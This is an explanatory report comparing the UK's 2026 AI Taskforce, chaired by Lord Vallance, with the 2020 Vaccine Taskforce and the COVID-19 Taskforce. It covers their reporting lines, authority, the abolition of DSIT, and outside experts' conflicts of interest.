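# The Covid-19 taskforce model behind the UK Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

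## The July 2026 announcement and the pandemic bodies it refers to

The AI Taskforce is a unit at the centre of the UK government that directs and carries out the government's strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Andy Burnham created it in July 2026 and made Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, its chair. The government has presented the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for it. The Vaccine Taskforce found and bought Covid-19 vaccines for the UK in 2020 and helped get them manufactured.

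This example would appeal to ministers because it has a better reputation than much of the rest of the British pandemic response. In December 2020 the UK became the first country to use the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a clinical trial, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, called the record of the UK's four governments a repeated case of "too little, too late".

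A different pandemic body with a similar name, the COVID-19 Taskforce, was a Cabinet Office team that coordinated pandemic strategy across departments and did not buy vaccines. At least one press report on the AI Taskforce has confused the two.

### What the government announced

Keir Starmer resigned as Prime Minister on 22 June 2026. Three weeks later, in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), Chatham House expected Burnham to take over within weeks. By 22 July he was in office, and that day the UK government set out his reorganisation of departments in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) to house his No.10 staff, the core of the Cabinet Office, a new regional growth office called No.10 North, and the AI Taskforce.

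He also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for AI policy since 2023. Science went to a renamed business department, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. The centre of government took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public bodies, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the state.

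Two days later the Cabinet Office set out the AI Taskforce's remit and leadership in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The taskforce is to transform public services, bring growth across the country and lead the adoption of AI across the public sector. Vallance chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. The taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, and it sits in the OPMC with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. Vallance also became chair of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a development partnership with local government, business and universities, on the same day. He had stopped being science minister only on 22 July, according to the dates in Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*.

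The announcement mentions the pandemic in half a sentence. It says the AI Taskforce would be "learning lessons from models such as the Vaccines Taskforce" (actually named the Vaccine Taskforce), which had shown that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could "drive extraordinary outcomes". This commits the government to rather little. The phrase "models such as" leaves room for other models, and the Cabinet Office spelled out no other lesson and gave no budget, headcount, numerical target or closing date. Narayan was warmer about the comparison. *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) quotes him promising to bring "the urgency and importance of the Vaccines Taskforce" to AI.

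In *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, published on the same day as the press release, Computer Weekly gave two names for the body on which the AI Taskforce is modelled. It wrote in the summary line under the headline that the government was "taking best practices from the UK's Covid-19 Taskforce", but in the main text it named the Vaccine Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office had. The government therefore clearly meant the Vaccine Taskforce, and the summary line is a slip.

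The slip is understandable because "taskforce" has no fixed meaning in British government. In *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Keenan points out that the word brings no formal designation or particular powers, and that nobody has written a playbook for setting one up. She writes that a taskforce is usually a group of officials at the centre of government who work under a senior minister, for a limited time, on a priority that no single department is responsible for. The COVID-19 Taskforce fits most of that description, but the Vaccine Taskforce fits it badly because it sat inside an ordinary department and a venture capitalist chaired it for most of 2020.

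### Departments, the centre and the money

What "empowered" could mean here depends on how the UK government is organised. It does most of its work through departments, such as those for health or defence. A politician, usually called the Secretary of State, heads each department, and a career official called the permanent secretary runs its staff. The most senior ministers meet as the Cabinet, chaired by the Prime Minister.

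The Prime Minister has an office at 10 Downing Street (No.10) but no large department. The Cabinet Office, which serves both the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, does most of the work of coordinating departments. The Cabinet Secretary is the country's most senior civil servant. People call this group "the centre", and central government in general "Whitehall", after the street where much of it sits.

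The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, sets departmental budgets and must agree to very large or unusual spending. To get that agreement, a public body writes a business case, a standard document that justifies the proposal before anyone commits the money. Each department also has an accounting officer, normally the permanent secretary, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends, even when a minister wants to move quickly.

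The Vaccine Taskforce moved fast while following these Whitehall rules. It agreed a business case of £5.2 billion with the Treasury in July 2020. According to the UK government's review, a panel of four ministers took its key spending decisions, and permanent secretaries and accounting officers gave the usual assurances.

### The Vaccine Taskforce and Vallance's part in it

Vallance was Government Chief Scientific Adviser from April 2018 to March 2023. In that post he advised the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science and ranked with the permanent secretaries. The fullest account of his work on vaccines comes from Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor and the Vaccine Taskforce's first chair. Bingham (2024), in *First witness statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, told the Covid Inquiry that she believed Vallance had established the taskforce in March 2020. He wanted a team of officials, separate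 from the Department of Health and Social Care, to concentrate on developing, buying and manufacturing Covid-19 vaccines.

The team began as a small group of civil servants in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), under Alexandra Jones, the department's director of science, research and innovation. By Bingham's account, they knew little about the drug industry or recent vaccine technology and had no close relationships with vaccine companies. Vallance tried to fill the gap with an External Advisory Board of people from universities and industry. He chaired the board, which met the BEIS team by video call every two weeks. On 1 April, Jones asked Bingham to join. Vallance had approved the nomination and had known Bingham since 2006, when he was leading research and development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

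Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, publicly launched the Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April. Bingham writes that Vallance and Jonathan Van-Tam, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer for England, led it at this stage. The UK government wrote in its review that Sharma asked the two men for "the scientific and clinical leadership needed", which could mean running the unit or guiding it while BEIS officials ran it from day to day.

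The arrangement lasted about a month. While on the advisory board, Bingham came to think that the UK needed people with industry experience working inside government on every stage from discovery through clinical trials to distribution, and Vallance agreed. On 5 May Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, asked her on behalf of Prime Minister Boris Johnson to chair a revised taskforce full time, led by industry experts. After consulting Vallance and others, she accepted the next day on conditions that included a direct line to the Prime Minister. She served from 16 May until December 2020, and Sir Richard Sykes succeeded her.

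A steering group of eleven ran the work under Bingham. She recruited the industry specialists. The Cabinet Secretary had picked Nick Elliott, a former soldier who came from the Ministry of Defence, as director general. Elliott built the civil service side and kept the unit within the rules. Clive Dix, Bingham's deputy, put together the team that sifted the candidate vaccines and recommended which to buy. Madelaine McTernan negotiated the contracts. Van-Tam was a member of the group and acted as a link to the health department. Vallance is not on Bingham's list of members.

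The dates of the vaccine deals also support this. The first, with AstraZeneca for the Oxford vaccine, came on 17 May, one day into Bingham's term, so most of the groundwork must have been done before she started. The UK struck the other six between 20 July and 16 November, while she was chair.

The Cabinet Office credited Vallance with much more than this record supports. In its press release, it described him as "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" and as "delivering the UK's vaccination programme". Computer Weekly repeated both claims as fact, and Markson wrote that he "spearheaded" the unit in 2020.

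"Leadership" fairly describes Vallance's role from March to the middle of May 2020. He had the idea, gathered the first outside advisers and was one of two people heading the unit when it launched. Bingham, with Elliott beside her, led the taskforce for the next seven months, when it signed most of its contracts. The word "spearheaded" is vague enough to be acceptable.

The second half of the claim is wrong about both the man and the unit. The Department of Health and Social Care was responsible throughout for deployment, meaning giving people the vaccine, and the UK government noted in its review that the deployment programme was separate from the Vaccine Taskforce. One of the seven goals that Bingham wrote in June 2020 was to draw up deployment plans with the health department, and Ruth Todd, who ran the taskforce's project management, handled that relationship. The taskforce therefore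 helped plan the campaign but did not deliver it. The distinction matters for AI because putting a tool to use in hospitals and council offices may be a much larger job than obtaining it.

This does not make Vallance a poor choice. According to Bingham's evidence, he saw early that civil servants with a part-time board of advisers would not be enough, and he backed a plan that put industry people in charge. His experience from 2020 is mainly in starting such a unit, but his new post corresponds to Bingham's, and his industry career was in medicines.

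### The COVID-19 Taskforce

The COVID-19 Taskforce came out of a different failure. In early 2020 the government ran its response through COBR, an emergency committee suited to short crises such as terrorist attacks. In March it added four Ministerial Implementation Groups, for health, public services, the economy and international matters. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid Inquiry, found in her November 2025 report on political decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that the groups duplicated each other's work and could not hold departments to account. The minister chairing each group also ran the department it was meant to scrutinise. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, described the structural performance of the Cabinet Office up to May 2020 as "chaotic".

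Two senior officials, Helen MacNamara and Martin Reynolds, reviewed the arrangements that month. On their recommendation, Johnson replaced the four groups with two Cabinet committees, one for strategy (Covid-S), which he chaired, and one for operations (Covid-O), which Michael Gove usually chaired. They also recommended a single unit in the Cabinet Office to give strategic leadership. This became the COVID-19 Taskforce, which operated from late May 2020 to 31 March 2022.

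The Covid-19 Taskforce's leaders were all career officials. Simon Case set up the unit and first led it while he was permanent secretary at No.10, as he confirmed at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). He became Cabinet Secretary in September 2020. James Bowler headed the taskforce from October 2020 to August 2021. Simon Ridley, who had run its policy and strategy work from the beginning, then led it until it closed.

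The unit produced advice. Its staff set the agendas and commissioned the papers for both committees, and took over putting questions to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. They gathered health, economic and social data from across Whitehall and briefed Johnson on the advantages and drawbacks of each option. They worked closely with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, and Vallance when drafting this advice. Vallance was therefore close to both pandemic bodies, as a founder of one and a scientific adviser to the other.

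Hallett credits the COVID-19 Taskforce with three improvements. Officials now knew which Cabinet Office team was responsible for supporting decisions. Johnson began to get a single, consistent line of advice from No.10 and the Cabinet Office. Someone was also made responsible for weighing health against the economy and schooling, which no team had done before. Without that, decisions had become what Thomas called a "tug-of-war", mainly between the health department and the Treasury.

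The improvement was slow, though, and the tug-of-war went on through the summer and into the autumn of 2020, even though the new unit already existed. Hallett concludes that the central teams in all four nations took time to define their roles and become fully effective. She recommends that each government design the operating procedures for such a taskforce before the next emergency.

Using a small team close to the Prime Minister also had a drawback. MacNamara told the Inquiry that the taskforce's officials in effect argued for a course of action and then took it to the committees for approval, bypassing the usual Cabinet process. She said the government involved fewer people and so lost "the richness of the balancing arguments" that other departments would have supplied. In *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, the Institute for Government interprets Hallett's findings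 as criticism that the unit lacked diverse thinking and was closed to outside voices, though the Institute acknowledges that the unit made government more coherent over time. The COVID-19 Taskforce and the Vaccine Taskforce were therefore close to opposites in their openness to outsiders.

No unit could stop Johnson from repeatedly changing his mind. He announced the second lockdown in England on 31 October 2020, six weeks after his advisers had first recommended restrictions, and Hallett attributes much of the delay to his indecision. Thomas said that the reversals left officials unsure what the Prime Minister wanted "whatever structure was in place". The COVID-19 Taskforce was as close to the Prime Minister as any unit in Whitehall, but how much it gained from that closeness depended on who held the office.

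### What is supposed to carry over

Computer Weekly's mistaken name is more accurate than it looks, because on paper the AI Taskforce has a good deal in common with the COVID-19 Taskforce. It sits among the Prime Minister's own staff and sets direction on a subject that touches every department. The Vaccine Taskforce sat in BEIS, and its first task was to obtain a product for others to give to patients, although it also had objectives for supply abroad and manufacturing at home. The government hopes to get the Vaccine Taskforce's results from a unit whose position in government is roughly that of the COVID-19 Taskforce. That may work, but the 2020 success is weaker evidence for it than the press release implies.

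People also disagree about what made the Vaccine Taskforce succeed, so a government could copy one of the suggested causes and miss the others. The Cabinet Office credited the taskforce's power and its clear line to the Prime Minister. Earlier in 2026, Darren Jones, a minister under Starmer, cited it as an example for a set of taskforces that would hire more flexibly, buy faster and skip some approvals. The Institute for Government said then that the Vaccine Taskforce had succeeded because of its high appetite for risk, outside expertise and relationships in one particular industry. Narayan credited urgency.

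The comparison depends on three practical questions. The first is whether a unit in the OPMC can make a department act against its wishes. The second is where the government will find people who know the AI industry as well as Bingham's recruits knew vaccines, and how it will handle their ties to the companies. The third is whether officials can approve and spend money as quickly as they did in 2020 without the urgency of an epidemic.

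## Authority: who reports to whom, and what the centre can order

The Vaccine Taskforce could do most of its work without giving orders to other departments. Bingham's account of her dealings with the rest of Whitehall gives no example of the unit overruling another department. It needed permission to spend large sums quickly, and she negotiated a short approval process before she took the job. The AI Taskforce has a harder task, because other departments and local bodies run most of the services it has to change.

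### Bingham's terms in 2020

Bingham accepted the chair in May 2020 on five conditions:

- a clear mandate and a line of reporting straight to the Prime Minister
- a place inside BEIS, with rapid decisions
- the ability to set up a dedicated budget across government, with timelines
- a term of six months
- the right to approve all communications in advance

Sir Mark Sedwill, then Cabinet Secretary, sent her a letter of appointment on 15 May that largely reflected these terms. In her evidence she does not explain the last term, which would have let her stop ministers from promising a vaccine too early. She complains elsewhere that scientists and doctors had raised false hopes in the media that spring.

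Bingham's first two conditions were that she report to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, and that she work in BEIS, another minister's department. Reporting to Johnson gave her standing in Whitehall. BEIS already housed the small vaccine team, and its officials knew how to prepare a business case and get a contract signed. She did not ask to work in the Cabinet Office, where the AI Taskforce's work is now based.

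Johnson set the taskforce three objectives: to secure vaccines for the UK, to see that other countries got a fair share, and to prepare the country for future pandemics. Bingham set the strategy and recruited the industry specialists. Each member of her steering group had one task and could hire people to do it. By the end of her term, more than 150 people worked across the taskforce. Its members negotiated directly with vaccine companies, while civil servants handled the formal side. BEIS officials approved smaller sums, and a panel of ministers approved larger ones. Sharma, as Business Secretary, answered to Parliament for the taskforce and its money.

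Bingham was an unpaid adviser and could not commit public money. She told the Inquiry that "only Ministers" took the final decisions. The Vaccine Taskforce had modest formal authority, but it strongly influenced what ministers bought because they had few other people to ask.

She also made little use of her line to the Prime Minister. She writes that she did not "have a great deal of interaction with him" beyond occasional text messages, although he supported her strongly throughout. The minister she dealt with regularly was Sharma, whose department housed her. She spoke to him most weekends and joined him at the Covid-O meetings that Michael Gove chaired, but only occasionally at meetings that Johnson chaired. Her access to Johnson may still have helped, since officials who knew she could call him had a reason to settle matters sooner, but her evidence does not show her using it to win an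 argument.

Bingham's relations with the Cabinet Office "were not easy". When she arrived, it was requiring BEIS officials to send status spreadsheets twice a week. From May onwards, its staff also kept trying to bring senior taskforce members into meetings about how to organise a vaccination campaign, before the team had chosen any vaccines. Bingham calls both an unnecessary distraction, and the taskforce, which was built for speed, found that the centre of government slowed it down. Her complaint about the meetings is weaker than the one about the spreadsheets, because someone had to plan the campaign early and she made deployment planning one of her own goals in June.

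### The AI Taskforce's reporting lines

Under the reporting lines the Cabinet Office set in July 2026, the taskforce's chair, Vallance, reports to Burnham, and the taskforce itself reports to Romeo and Narayan.

It is less clear who runs the taskforce. The Cabinet Office wrote that Narayan "will lead" the unit, and Computer Weekly described him as its head. But *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (Civil Service World, 10 August 2026) named Ollie Ilott, a civil servant one grade below permanent secretary, as its leader. Most likely, Narayan takes political responsibility, Ilott manages the staff, and Vallance advises on direction and takes problems to Burnham, but the government has not publicly said how the roles are divided.

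Two other people have a place in the structure but no stated role in the chain of command. The Cabinet Office put the unit "with" Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in the OPMC, but did not say whether she can instruct it. The UK government wrote in its July fact sheet that a Prime Ministerial adviser on AI would support the taskforce, but did not name the adviser. The Cabinet Office did not mention the post when it announced Vallance's appointment two days later, though he may fill it himself.

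In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described the AI Taskforce as "reporting directly to the Prime Minister and chaired by Lord Vallance". In July, only the chair reported directly to the Prime Minister. Either the arrangement had changed or Narayan was describing it loosely. The difference would matter in a dispute with a department, because staff who report to the Prime Minister can take it straight to No.10, while staff who report to Narayan and Romeo must first persuade one of them to raise it.

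Responsibility is clearest in Parliament, where Narayan answers for AI policy. He made the October statement on behalf of the Cabinet Office, and a month earlier the chair of the Commons science committee sent him questions on AI safety. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also shows one way responsibility is divided. She addressed it to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department because he holds a joint post, as Computer Weekly reported in *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*.

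Narayan's rank is also a weakness. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member, as Ball (2026) notes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Sharma, by contrast, was Secretary of State for the department where the Vaccine Taskforce worked. Narayan will often have to ask Secretaries of State, who outrank him, to change how their departments operate.

The 2020 arrangement also involved a lot of people. Bingham reported to Johnson, the Cabinet Secretary had chosen her director general, Sharma answered to Parliament, and four ministers approved the spending. It seems to have worked because they were all dealing with the same short list of contracts, and because nearly everyone below the Prime Minister who had to act on those contracts was in BEIS or on the panel. The people who have to act on AI in public services, by contrast, are spread across government.

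### Whether it can order a department to act

The government has not announced a power of direction for the AI Taskforce, which would be a formal power to order another body to do something. Its stated purpose is "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI", which puts it in charge of that strategy but leaves departments under their own ministers. By early December 2026, the government appeared not to have published terms of reference, which would normally set out what a unit may decide and whom it must consult.

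Departments keep their legal powers and budgets, so the taskforce has to rely on the ordinary methods of British government. A Prime Minister can dismiss a minister who will not cooperate, so a request that clearly comes from him is hard to refuse. But his time is limited, and departments can tell whether he wants something himself or only a unit in his office does.

Narayan's October statement gives some idea of how this works. The Government Cyber Unit had run two pilots that used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 548 government code repositories, across 18 "participating" departments. The word "participating" suggests that the departments had agreed to take part. Narayan extended the programme and promised to "continue to work with" departments on their riskiest systems, but he did not claim that anyone could compel them. His plans for responding to serious incidents involving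 AI agents relied on the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI. He mentioned the AI Taskforce only near the end, as the body "spearheading" the wider programme. The statement was mainly about security, so the taskforce may be more active on public services than this implies.

Some supporters of the taskforce want it to have much more power. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence argue that it should be able to direct any department that holds up British progress in AI, and they name the energy and housing ministries. They would also let it put important projects into existing fast-track schemes and set the Foreign Office's objectives in international negotiations on AI. Lawrence is a former special adviser at the Treasury, and both draw on their time in government, where they say ministers and officials too often treated AI as one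 more policy area.

Coleman and Lawrence's main example is data centres. They cite an estimate by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the electricity grid takes ten months longer. A taskforce with powers of direction could bring data centres into the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure. It could also have its aims written into the government's policy statement for Ofgem, the energy regulator. Coleman and Lawrence expect this to cause friction between departments and think it should. They trust Vallance to manage it tactfully because they saw him coordinate several departments' work on the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor.

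The proposal is right that a unit that can only persuade will struggle to shorten a queue for grid connections when the energy ministry has other priorities. The AI Taskforce could spend years on such matters without settling them. Coleman and Lawrence's appeal to 2020 is less convincing. They write that the Vaccine Taskforce had "sweeping powers" and pulled levers across several departments, and that similar levers were indispensable to its success. Bingham's evidence supports them on the fast approval of spending but gives little support for the rest. For example, the health department told the taskforce to plan for 30 million people at risk from Covid-19, and the taskforce took that figure as given and built its buying strategy around it.

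Letting the AI Taskforce give orders to ministries would also complicate accountability. If it ordered the energy ministry to change its rules, the Energy Secretary would have to defend in Parliament a decision that someone else had made. Vallance is no longer a minister, so giving him this power would give him more authority than Bingham had. Giving it to Narayan would be easier to defend, but he would be commanding ministers senior to him. A narrow version might work, in which the Prime Minister gives the order and the taskforce only drafts it.

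### The Cabinet committee on AI

Burnham announced something closer to that narrow version on 30 November 2026. He told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that he would create and chair a Cabinet committee on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave the new committee's purpose as "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely".

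A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can take decisions on behalf of the whole Cabinet, and by convention every minister must then support those decisions. Such a committee could give the AI Taskforce much of the authority it lacks. Narayan could bring it a dispute with the energy ministry, the Energy Secretary could argue back, and Burnham could decide. The department would then have an instruction from its minister's own colleagues, and the minister could defend the decision in Parliament as a collective one.

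The committee will help only if it meets often and deals with practical disputes. The Prime Minister's Office did not say in its announcement how often the committee would meet or who would sit on it, and did not mention the AI Taskforce. The taskforce would be the natural body to prepare the committee's papers, but another Cabinet Office team could do that.

The same day, after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham asked the department to take forward an expert-led review and asked Romeo to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The centre can evidently get departments to act when the Prime Minister asks in person and the danger is obvious. Persuading a reluctant department to redesign a benefits service around AI takes longer, and he is unlikely to intervene so directly each time.

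### Which pandemic unit it resembles

Set beside the two bodies of 2020, the AI Taskforce has borrowed from both.

| | Vaccine Taskforce | COVID-19 Taskforce | AI Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | BEIS | Cabinet Office | OPMC |
| Chair | Bingham, reporting to the Prime Minister | None | Vallance, reporting to the Prime Minister |
| Senior official | Nick Elliott | Simon Case, James Bowler, then Simon Ridley | Ollie Ilott |
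| Main work | Choosing and buying vaccines | Advice and coordination across departments | AI strategy and adoption across the public sector |
| Who takes the large decisions | A panel of four ministers | Two Cabinet committees | Not stated; possibly the new Cabinet committee |

The role of chair is the feature most clearly taken from the Vaccine Taskforce. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, as Bingham did, and works alongside a director general, as she did with Elliott. As far as the Cabinet Office has disclosed, he lacks most of her other terms. It announced no dedicated budget, fixed term or control over communications, and it placed him at the centre of government, whereas she had asked to be placed in a department.

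Below the level of the chair, the AI Taskforce looks much more like the COVID-19 Taskforce, which also worked from the centre of government on a subject that cut across departments. The new Cabinet committee strengthens the resemblance, because the COVID-19 Taskforce served a committee on pandemic strategy that Johnson chaired.

Ilott's career also suggests a coordinating role for the unit, though one appointment does not settle what it will become. According to his DSIT biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he led the COVID-19 Taskforce's strategy team and later ran the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office. He was also a founding director of AISI, so he has helped to build a technical organisation too. But he knows from the inside how a central team gets departments to agree, and that may be the most useful experience for leading a unit with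 this structure.

The best argument against the comparison with the COVID-19 Taskforce is that the AI Taskforce has to implement its strategy, while the COVID-19 Taskforce mostly prepared decisions for ministers. If Ilott's staff end up buying systems and installing them in hospitals, the Vaccine Taskforce will be the better comparison. So far the government has announced a remit to implement the strategy without the powers needed to do it. On present evidence, the unit is a coordinating team with a prominent chair, and its first results are more likely to be clearer advice and fewer contradictory policies than quick changes to public services.

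### The dispute over moving AI to the centre

The Institute for Government has praised and condemned Burnham's reorganisation. Its chief executive, Hannah White, called the creation of the OPMC "excellent news" in *Burnham’s OPMC creation follows IfG’s Commission on the Centre of Government recommendations*. An Institute commission had proposed something similar in 2024. It found No.10 "underpowered but compulsively involved in detail" and too closed to outside expertise, and the Cabinet Office bloated and unfocused. It recommended one department to support the Prime Minister and Cabinet and a separate one for the civil service.

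The Institute objects to the abolition of DSIT. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop calls it a mistake and argues that the department had a clear logic because it could consider AI together with other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital strategy. She concedes that DSIT struggled at first to influence other departments, but thinks Burnham should have given it more backing. Reorganisations of this kind can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and DSIT had only just recovered from the last one.

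Her most specific complaint is about the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and improves online public services. It moved to the culture department along with the Incubator for AI, a team that develops AI tools for government. As a result, neither of the two departments the AI minister works across has these engineers. The AI Taskforce is responsible for spreading AI through the public sector, but many of the people who could build the tools answer to a different minister.

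The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The 2024 commission wanted a centre that was stronger on strategy and delegated whatever the rest of government could manage. An AI strategy unit fits that description well, but leading the adoption of AI across the public sector fits it less well because it means close involvement in other organisations' daily work. By the commission's reasoning, Burnham could have kept the strategy in the OPMC and left the practical work with a department.

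The chair of a House of Commons committee recalled at a hearing that the government had moved the Incubator for AI and the central digital office from the Cabinet Office to DSIT to support plans for AI adoption. Burnham has now moved responsibility for adoption back to the Cabinet Office for the same stated reason, and has sent the incubator elsewhere. Since responsibility has moved in opposite directions, it is hard to believe that both transfers were the obvious way to speed up adoption.

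The history of GDS gives some evidence on whether the centre is a good base, but Dunlop and Ball read it differently. Dunlop writes that GDS "struggled to implement digital transformation from the Cabinet Office", so moving AI there may not help. Ball writes that GDS had considerable early success after its launch in 2011, and that it relied on the Cabinet Office's power to "strong-arm" reluctant departments. Both accounts can be right if that support was strong at the start and weakened later. In that case, being based at the centre would help the AI Taskforce only for as long as senior ministers were willing to spend time on its disputes.

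DSIT also had critics. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former civil servant, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among its problems. Its abolition still drew immediate objections. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that an urgent question in the Lords had put ministers under pressure to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science. One consultant who works closely with government told Ball that he expected to get nothing done before September or October while officials found out who they now worked for. The Vaccine Taskforce also began with a change of leadership, but the government was not breaking up its parent department at the time.

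Ball warns that AI policy may now be spread too thinly for anyone to control. The business department has taken on AI adoption and preparedness along with emerging technologies, the culture department has the incubator, and the OPMC has the AI Taskforce and AISI. Dunlop accepts that the change will not be reversed soon and asks Burnham to demand "more clarity of responsibilities". Terms of reference for the AI Taskforce would be a good first step, particularly if they set out who decides when Narayan and another minister disagree.

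## Outside experts and their conflicts of interest

The Vaccine Taskforce depended on people from the drug industry to judge which vaccines the UK should buy. Some of them had business interests in the field through the same careers that made them experts. In 2020 the government could manage these conflicts fairly well because a Covid-19 vaccine was a narrow product with few likely makers. AI companies can sell to almost every part of the public sector, so the AI Taskforce will find it harder to recruit experts who have no business ties to its suppliers.

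### Industry specialists and officials in 2020

BEIS took on vaccines partly because it already knew the industry. Jones (2025) told the Covid Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* that the department had strong links to drug companies through the Office for Life Sciences, a unit it ran jointly with the health department. Bingham thought much less of the team's contacts. Dix (2025) went further in *First Witness Statement of Clive James Dix PhD*, saying the civil service had no industrial or scientific expertise in vaccines. Both sides may be right, since officials can know an industry well enough to discuss tax and investment without being able to judge whether a factory will deliver.

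Vallance's External Advisory Board provided that knowledge, but some of its members had a stake in the outcome. They included Mene Pangalos, a senior AstraZeneca executive, and Robin Shattock, who led Imperial College London's vaccine project. By the time Dix joined, the board and BEIS had decided to fund the Oxford and Imperial vaccines and to help license the Oxford one to AstraZeneca. Dix does not allege that either man influenced a decision about his own vaccine, and Jones writes that board members had to declare their interests. The board held its last regular meeting on 3 July 2020, and many members then joined the taskforce as contractors or secondees (staff on loan from another employer). People leading the development of a vaccine did not join, which Jones says also reduced the risk of conflicts.

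The Steering Group took over the direction of the work. Bingham lists eleven members:

| Member | Background | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Bingham | Biotechnology investment | Chair; strategy and industry recruits |
| Clive Dix | Drug research and biotechnology companies | Deputy chair; choosing vaccines |
| Nick Elliott | Army, Network Rail, Ministry of Defence | Director general; the civil service side |
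| Ian McCubbin | Medicines manufacturing | Production |
| Steve Bates | BioIndustry Association, a trade body | Industry advice and plans for future pandemics |
| Divya Chadha Manek | National Institute for Health Research | Clinical trials |
| Madelaine McTernan | Private sector, then UK Government Investments | Negotiating contracts |
| Ruth Todd | Factory management, Ministry of Defence | Project management and security |
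| Tim Colley | Diplomacy | Relations with other countries |
| Dan Osgood | BEIS | Managing the BEIS team; business cases |
| Jonathan Van-Tam | Deputy Chief Medical Officer | Link to the health department |

The membership changed over time, and Dix gives a somewhat different list for late May. On Bingham's list, only she, Dix, McCubbin and Bates came directly from industry. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she pointed out that several of the civil servants had also worked in the private sector, and she said officials handled contracts, project management and diplomacy very well. Only a few of the taskforce's 150 or more people needed rare knowledge. Dix recruited about ten specialists through his own contacts, and some worked for weeks before they had a contract. They used published data and conversations with companies to cut a list of around 200 candidate vaccines to about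 15, then questioned those companies closely about their trials, factories and timetables.

The clearest example of the team's value is a contract it stopped. When Dix arrived, a deal with the American company Moderna was ready to sign, and Johnson, Hancock and Rishi Sunak, the Chancellor, supported it. The government would have paid several hundred million pounds, with no refund, for doses due in September 2020. Dix's team concluded that Moderna had too little manufacturing capacity to deliver before spring 2021. He says he came under considerable pressure to call the vaccine acceptable and refused. The government later agreed to buy a few million doses for March or April 2021, and they arrived late. This is Dix's account, but the late delivery supports his judgement.

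Specialists had this influence only while the chair had authority. Dix stood in as chair when Bingham left in December 2020. McTernan, by then director general, sent him a draft letter of appointment that Dix said "essentially limited my role to chairing meetings". Bingham's letter had given her the power to approve all taskforce business, and Dix wanted the same, along with a direct line to a minister. He never got a letter he could accept, and he had much less say under the changed terms than before, though he was working with many of the same officials. He also objected to the government's purchase of vaccine doses from India, which nobody had consulted him about, and he resigned in April 2021.

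### The management consultants

When Bingham started work in May 2020, she found that BEIS officials had given a well-known management consultancy the job of surveying candidate vaccines and recommending which ones to buy. The firm had no specialist expertise in discovering, developing or making vaccines. Bingham told Elliott that the taskforce could not outsource this job to people who lacked the necessary knowledge and relationships, and she gave it to Dix's team.

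Her broader reason, she told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, was that civil servants hire consultants by default, and a government that always does so never builds its own expertise. She objected to paying a firm without specialists to make the most important judgement in the programme, but she did not object to every outside supplier. The taskforce paid for a commercial database of vaccines in development and used lawyers from Clifford Chance.

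Her own recruits were also temporary, which weakens her broader argument. Dix writes that he knows of no process for passing on the taskforce's experience to the UK Health Security Agency, which inherited part of its work. The secondees gave the government much better advice than the consultants could have, but they probably did not leave it with much more knowledge of its own.

In June 2020 Dix's team advised the government to stop funding the Imperial vaccine, which had no large drug company behind it and no proper supply chain. Todd's office hired a consultancy, Newton, to check the finding, and Dix says it took another six months to agree with him. Some check was reasonable, because Dix had picked his team through personal contacts and the decision affected a leading British university. But a second opinion from other vaccine specialists would probably have been quicker and more useful.

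### Conflict checks and personal connections

Before Bingham took the post, a health department official examined all her business activities that could cause a conflict of interest, and the Cabinet Office signed off the result. She also completed a BEIS declaration and updated it during her term. She left the board of Alchemab, a biotechnology company, and an Oxford University committee on spin-out companies, partly to free up time. Bingham calls the checks "thorough and impressive".

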